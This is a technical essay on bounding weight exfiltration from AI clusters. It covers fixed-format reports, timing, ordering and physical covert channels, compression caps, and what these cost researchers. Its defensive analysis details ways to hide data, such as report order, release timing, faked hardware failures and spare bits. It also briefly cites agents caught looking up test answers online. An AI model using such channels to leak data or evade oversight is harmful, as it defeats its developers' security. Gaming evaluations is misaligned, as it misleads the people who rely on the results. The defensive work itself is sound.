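The proof only requires counting. Suppose the payload is k random bits, so there are 2ᵏ equally likely payloads. The attacker's software and the accomplice can agree on any code in advance and share any secret keys they like. When a message arrives, the accomplice makes one guess. Only N different messages exist, so the accomplice can guess at most N of the payloads correctly, and the chance of success is at most:

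N / 2ᵏ

An accomplice can be certain of recovering k bits from a release with N possible values only if k is no larger than log₂ N, and each extra bit halves the chance of success. For example, a report that contains only one of eight status codes can carry 3 bits, and an accomplice who tries to read 5 bits from it will be right at most a quarter of the time. Random choices cannot help, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed ones and does no better than the best of them. Over r releases there are Nʳ possible sequences, so the total is at most r × log₂ N bits.

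The guard doesn't need to know what honest reports look like, and the limit also covers perfectly disguised payloads that no detector can find.

### What the bound requires

N has to count everything the accomplice can observe. What the accomplice can observe depends first on the parser, the part of the guard that reads each report and checks its fields. If the parser forwards different spellings of the same value unchanged, each spelling adds to N. A more serious flaw could let a malformed report take over the guard, and the bound would no longer hold. Fixed formats reduce both risks because every report has the same length and fields, which keeps the parser simple.

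The guard also has to fix the release times. The defender needs a complete list of exits, which should include the reports, error messages, disks, printed pages and the acknowledgements that the cluster sends when a file arrives.

### Twenty metrics and a status code

Suppose a cluster runs 10,000 small evaluations a day. Each one sends 20 metrics and one of eight status codes, such as "finished" or "out of memory". Every metric has three digits and a fixed decimal point, so it can take 1,000 values, for example from 0.00 to 9.99. The limit for one report is:

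log₂ N = 20 × log₂ 1,000 + log₂ 8 ≈ 202.3 bits

A simple binary format uses 10 bits for each metric and 3 for the status code, or 203 bits per report. The day's 10,000 reports come to about 254 kB. The table shows how long a thief would need to move the 1 TB model by filling every report with payload.

| Daily exports | Total per day | Model compressed 16 times | Model compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
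| 10,000 reports | 254 kB | 670 years | 108 years |
| The reports and one unrestricted 10 MB file | 10.3 MB | 17 years | 2.7 years |
| The reports and ten such files | 100 MB | 20 months | 100 days |

One unrestricted file can carry 39 times as much as a day's 10,000 reports combined, so allowing one every 39 days would double the leak. If a cluster allows one a day, removing a digit from every metric would reduce the total leak by less than 1 percent. The developer would reduce it much more by making unrestricted files smaller or less frequent.

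Small additions to the format can also greatly increase how much data a report can leak. A comment field of 40 characters, each with 64 possible values, adds 240 bits and more than doubles the report's capacity. Letting the decimal point move among ten positions adds about 3 bits per metric. If the software pads each report from 203 to 208 bits to fill whole bytes, the guard has to set the five spare bits to zero, or they could carry another 6 kB a day.

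The format protects encryption keys much less than it protects weights. One report can't hold a 256-bit key, but two can, and the day's reports could hold about 7,900 keys.

### Order and time of release

If the cluster's software can send the 10,000 reports in any order, the order can carry log₂ 10,000! ≈ 118,000 bits, or about 15 kB a day. If it can choose the second at which it sends each report, the timing can carry about 16 bits per report, or 20 kB a day, including the information in the order.

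Order and timing add only 20 kB to the 254 kB, which shortens the time needed to steal the weights from 670 years to about 620. They matter more when a trusted machine has recomputed every metric, because the attacker then has little choice over the values and the release times may be the largest remaining channel.

The guard can close both the timing and ordering channels by holding the reports, sorting them and releasing them together at a fixed time. It should sort them by request numbers that a system outside the cluster assigned before the jobs began. If the cluster assigned the numbers, its software could control the order by choosing them.

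Some jobs will fail to produce a report. For these, the guard can send a standard "no result" record, which counts as one more permitted message. Changing N to N + 1 adds practically nothing to the 202 bits.

Researchers may have to wait up to 24 hours for a daily batch. Hourly batches would shorten the wait, but the guard must decide in advance which batch each report belongs to. Otherwise the software could leak data by delaying reports, since the choice among 24 batches would carry 4.6 bits per report, or nearly 6 kB a day.

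Timing is a much larger problem at a busy site that serves customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* considers a 100-gigabit link whose gateway releases traffic every hundredth of a second. The number of packets in each interval could carry about 19 bits, or about 20 MB a day, which is 80 times the total for the 10,000 reports. The order in which packets from different connections leave could carry even more. The paper proposes fixing both the order of the connections and the number of packets for each.

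The same paper estimates how much an attacker could signal by faking hardware failures. At normal failure rates, a cluster of 200,000 processors would have about 96 failures a day. An attacker could encode 13 bits in the point at which each failure interrupted an answer, or about 1 kbit a day in total. The paper concludes that preventing even single bits from leaking is "likely futile".

### Fifty years of covert channels

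*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The program should return its results to the customer and reveal nothing to the program's owner. But it could leak data through the bill, for example, because the owner has to receive the bill and the program can encode data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but reducing it to zero would take much more drastic measures.

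Lampson proposed a rule he called masking, under which the customer determines everything the program puts into such channels. The customer would calculate the bill from published rates, as companies do with purchase orders. A guard that assigns request numbers and release times from outside the cluster applies the same rule. Lampson recognized that enforcing it could be burdensome, for instance because it might require slowing the program down. For customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested the less burdensome option of limiting each channel's capacity.

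Lampson also saw that the defender must list and block every channel, and doubted that anyone could do this rigorously for even a moderately complex system. His note introduced the term "covert channel", and one of his examples was a program's effect on the computer's speed. He pointed out that a sender can use any nonzero effect, however small, to get a message through reliably, although the rate may be very low.

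The US government later quantified acceptable rates. The National Computer Security Center's criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, appeared in 1983 and became a Department of Defense standard in 1985. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* calls a channel high-bandwidth if it exceeds 100 bits per second, because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed. The next table applies its thresholds to a 256-bit key and to the 1 TB model after 16-fold compression.

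| Rate | Guidance in the Orange Book | Time to leak the key | Time to leak the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | Anything faster is "high" | 2.6 seconds | 160 years |
| 1 bit per second | Anything slower is acceptable in most settings | 4 minutes | 16,000 years |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | Systems should be able to audit anything faster | 43 minutes | 160,000 years |

The 10,000 daily reports average 23.5 bits per second, which exceeds the Orange Book's acceptable range. Those thresholds were meant for computers that held classified documents, where a few hundred bits could be a serious loss. A developer protecting only the weights can tolerate far more leakage. The Orange Book also notes that slowing a covert channel often slows legitimate users.

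Acknowledgements were a particularly awkward case. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, by Kang and Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL), looked at messages from a less secret system to a more secret one. The link is unreliable unless the receiver acknowledges messages, because the sender can't otherwise tell what has arrived. But the more secret system can then signal to the sender by varying how quickly it replies. *Directed information and the NRL network pump*, by Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2010), explains that the NRL Pump sits between the two systems, stores messages, and adds random variation to the timing of the acknowledgements.

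An isolated cluster has the same problem whenever a researcher sends in code or data. Random delays make signalling harder, but the defender then has to work out how much information still gets through. Acknowledgements sent at fixed times are easier to analyse. If each one has only two possible values, "received" or "not received", it carries at most 1 bit.

### Regular traffic in practice

In *IOValve*, Lee, Drean and colleagues (2025) built a system that sends encrypted packets of equal size at equal intervals, whatever the main computer is doing. It sends dummy data when there is no real data to send. The system runs on a programmable network card with its own processor and memory.

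A schedule is not enough if untrusted software can disturb it. For example, software on the main computer could delay a network card's packets by overloading the memory the card reads from. IOValve avoids this by having the card copy data into its own memory before sending it. The untrusted software can still slow the copying, but the card keeps sending packets on time.

The overhead was low. Fine-tuning two Llama 3 models took 2.1 to 4.1 percent longer, and answering questions in batches was 1.4 percent slower. The main components total about 2,200 lines of code, excluding libraries. A research guard's workload would be even lighter, since a constant stream large enough for 254 kB a day is negligible on any modern network.

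IOValve protects against someone watching the network, but the intended recipient can decrypt the packets and read whatever the software put in them. A research guard therefore needs both regular traffic and a fixed format. Lee and colleagues assume that the card is the computer's only network device and that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

### Exits through the walls

That last assumption matters because a guard can count only the bits that pass through it. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys other ways data can leave a building, including radio waves, sound, power cables and cooling water. It reports an experiment in which ordinary memory chips transmitted 100,000 bits per second by radio through 15 cm of concrete. At that rate, the 1 TB model, compressed 16-fold, would leak in about two months if somebody could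 keep a receiver by the wall. In another experiment, software sent 1,000 bits per second along the power lines by varying how much electricity a processor used.

The post, from a non-profit research institute, argues that inspectors who want to check how another country uses its AI chips should tolerate leaks of a few thousand bits per second, because this makes the defences much cheaper. At 5,000 bits per second, a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take more than three years to leak. The post estimates that suitable enclosures, sensors and jammers would cost less than 1 percent of the price of the cluster. This is an early estimate, based on three weeks of research.

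For a research cluster with strict formats, that tolerance would be too high. A leak of 5,000 bits per second is 54 MB a day, more than 200 times what the 10,000 reports can carry. At that rate, the model that would take 670 years to leak through reports would leak through physical channels in about three. Removing digits from a report makes little sense until the capacity of the physical channels is similar to that of the reports.

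MIRI also assumes the adversary loses if caught even once. That may be true of a country that has signed an agreement, but a weight thief loses only if caught before the copy is complete.

An AI developer has some advantages over the inspectors in MIRI's scenario, who must suspect the building's owner. The developer controls its own building and can keep receivers away from the walls. The SL5 Standard already requires shielded racks for systems that process the protected models. According to MIRI, tests suggest that some enclosures built to the same specification weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion over a wide range of frequencies.

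### Paying for text by the bit

Some results need to be reported in free text. The guard can allow this and still keep a firm limit on the leak by restricting the text's length after compression. Only 2ᴸ messages are exactly L bits long, so a message of that length carries at most L bits, whatever its content.

A language model can act as the compressor. It estimates the probability p of each token in turn, and arithmetic coding stores the token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with an estimated probability of 50 percent takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. Ordinary sentences therefore become very short, while gibberish uses up much more of the sender's cap. The attacker can bypass the compressor and send payload directly, but every bit still counts toward the cap.

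Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how far such methods can shrink a model's answers. They report the compressed size as a ratio to the size of the same text stored at a fixed number of bits per token, about 16.6 for their vocabulary. The table applies their ratios to the earlier example of 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each, which take up 2.4 MB as an ordinary text file and 1 MB at the fixed number of bits per token.

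| Method | Ratio | Size of 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| gzip, a standard compression program | 0.77 | 800 kB |
| Language model | 0.18 | 190 kB |
| Language model adapted to the topic | 0.09 | 93 kB |
| Concise rewrite, then compression | 0.034–0.039 | 35–40 kB |
| Ten yes-or-no answers per question | 0.0006–0.0037 | 1.25 kB |

These ratios come from different kinds of text, so the sizes are approximate. The first three are for real chat conversations, the fourth is for answers to competition mathematics problems, and the last is for tests in mathematics, science and programming.

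Topic-adapted compression is the most useful for research because it preserves every word. Under a cap of 1 MB a day, a researcher could receive about ten complete sets of answers instead of less than half of one. However, the machine outside the cluster has to reproduce the compressor's probabilities exactly, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that small numerical differences can prevent this. The operators would need the same control over chips and software that makes exact replay possible.

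The last row works like the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the cluster attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. The large model inside answers them, and the small model revises its solution. Only the ten answers have to leave the cluster, which can run its own copy of the small model to work out the questions.

Among problems that the small model had failed and a stronger one had solved, this method corrected 23 to 72 percent in the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent in the harder ones. The 72 percent figure comes from only 12 problems. The large model could also see the correct solution when it answered, which would not be possible for a new research question.

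Much of the improvement came from the small model checking its own work. It corrected 19.1 percent of the school mathematics problems when it answered its own questions, compared with 23.3 percent when the large model answered them. On problems from one mathematics competition, it corrected 10.8 percent by itself and only 6.9 percent with the large model. In 31 percent of the problems the small model corrected, the large model had answered "yes" to every question and so had not pointed out any mistake.

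A companion post by one of the researchers, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, uses the ratios to estimate theft times for a company that sends out 1 TB of text a day and has a 1 TB model. If the cap matches the normal traffic, a thief needs 1 day to steal the model without compression, 10 with the adapted compressor and 20 with concise rewriting. Ten-bit answers would extend this to 250 days if they always worked, but the post says they are not ready for use.

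A reader objected that somebody would surely notice if every customer's request failed for a whole day. The reader thought it mattered more how much spare capacity the cap left above normal traffic and how long an obvious attack could last. The researcher agreed that real caps would need room for busy periods, but valued a limit that did not depend on anyone noticing and that engineers could check in fewer than 200 lines of code or by looking at the width of a wire.

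Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the same compression methods also let a thief extract more knowledge with each bit. An accomplice who already has a similar model needs only the information that model lacks. The log₂ N bound still limits the number of bits leaked, but not how useful they are to the attacker.

The comments on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* contain another idea that suits a research guard well. The person asking a question could specify the form of the answer, and existing software could count how many strings that form allows. The base-2 logarithm of this count is the most bits the answer can carry. Researchers could then have a daily limit in bits and decide whether to use it on many numbers or a few sentences. The researcher must specify the form, because malware in the cluster would choose the one that can carry the most data.

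### What researchers lose

Someone has to design a fixed format in advance, so it is worst at reporting what nobody expected. For example, a table of pass-or-fail marks would have recorded a success for the agents that Kapoor and colleagues caught looking up answers online. A new kind of hardware fault might appear only as the status code "other".

A researcher who sees that code can still tell that something needs investigating, and the code adds no capacity if it is already one of the eight. The researcher will usually then request the log, which is an exception to the fixed format. Malware can cause strange failures to get such exceptions approved, so the developer should limit the total size of exceptions per day as well as review each request.

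Interpretability research is the hardest to fit into a narrow format. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer produces 10,000 numbers of 16 bits for every token. A complete record would take 2 MB per token, so the 5 percent cap on the 1 TB model would let a researcher export records for only about 68 tokens a day.

The SL5 Standard would have researchers do this work inside the enclave and send out summaries, but their screens would have to be inside too. A screen in a remote office would receive its picture across the boundary, and at 3 MB per uncompressed image, 45 images would use up the day's 137 MB. Researchers might therefore have to travel to the site, where the standard bans cameras and wireless devices. The enclave also runs only tested and signed code, which is a major inconvenience for someone debugging a program who wants to change it every few minutes.

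Large training runs may also suffer, because large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may make training across several sites infeasible. They speculate that training could instead synchronize the sites once a day by moving disks between them, but they list the problem as an open question and ask for other ideas.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much these restrictions slow research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect major organizational trade-offs at the two highest levels of protection for algorithmic secrets, including limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of those measures could take years to prepare.

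### Sites with one job

Narrow formats are easier to accept at a site that only runs finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes building SL5 facilities for this purpose. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them through one-way links, and uses mathematical proofs to check the protocols between them. The software is fixed, and network connections and physical access are limited.

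RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, but in its new report it says that developers could build these sites today with proven technology, though they would first have to produce a detailed design and a prototype. RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and trials, and accepts that the restrictions make them unsuitable for many other uses.

Comer and Young (2026) reached similar conclusions in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, on protecting an AI data centre from a hostile state. They chose a special-purpose data centre with fixed software, no networking, very few people on site and a tolerance for delays. They thought adding controls to a general-purpose one had "limited upside".

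A research cluster cannot keep its software fixed in this way, because much of the work is changing the software. It can still separate routine evaluations from everything else and give each a share of the outbound cap. With a cap of 1 MB a day, even a thief who compressed the weights 100-fold would need 27 years to send them out. The 10,000 fixed-format reports would use 254 kB of each day's cap, and the rest would cover four compressed sets of 1,000 answers and 18 log excerpts of 20 kB each.
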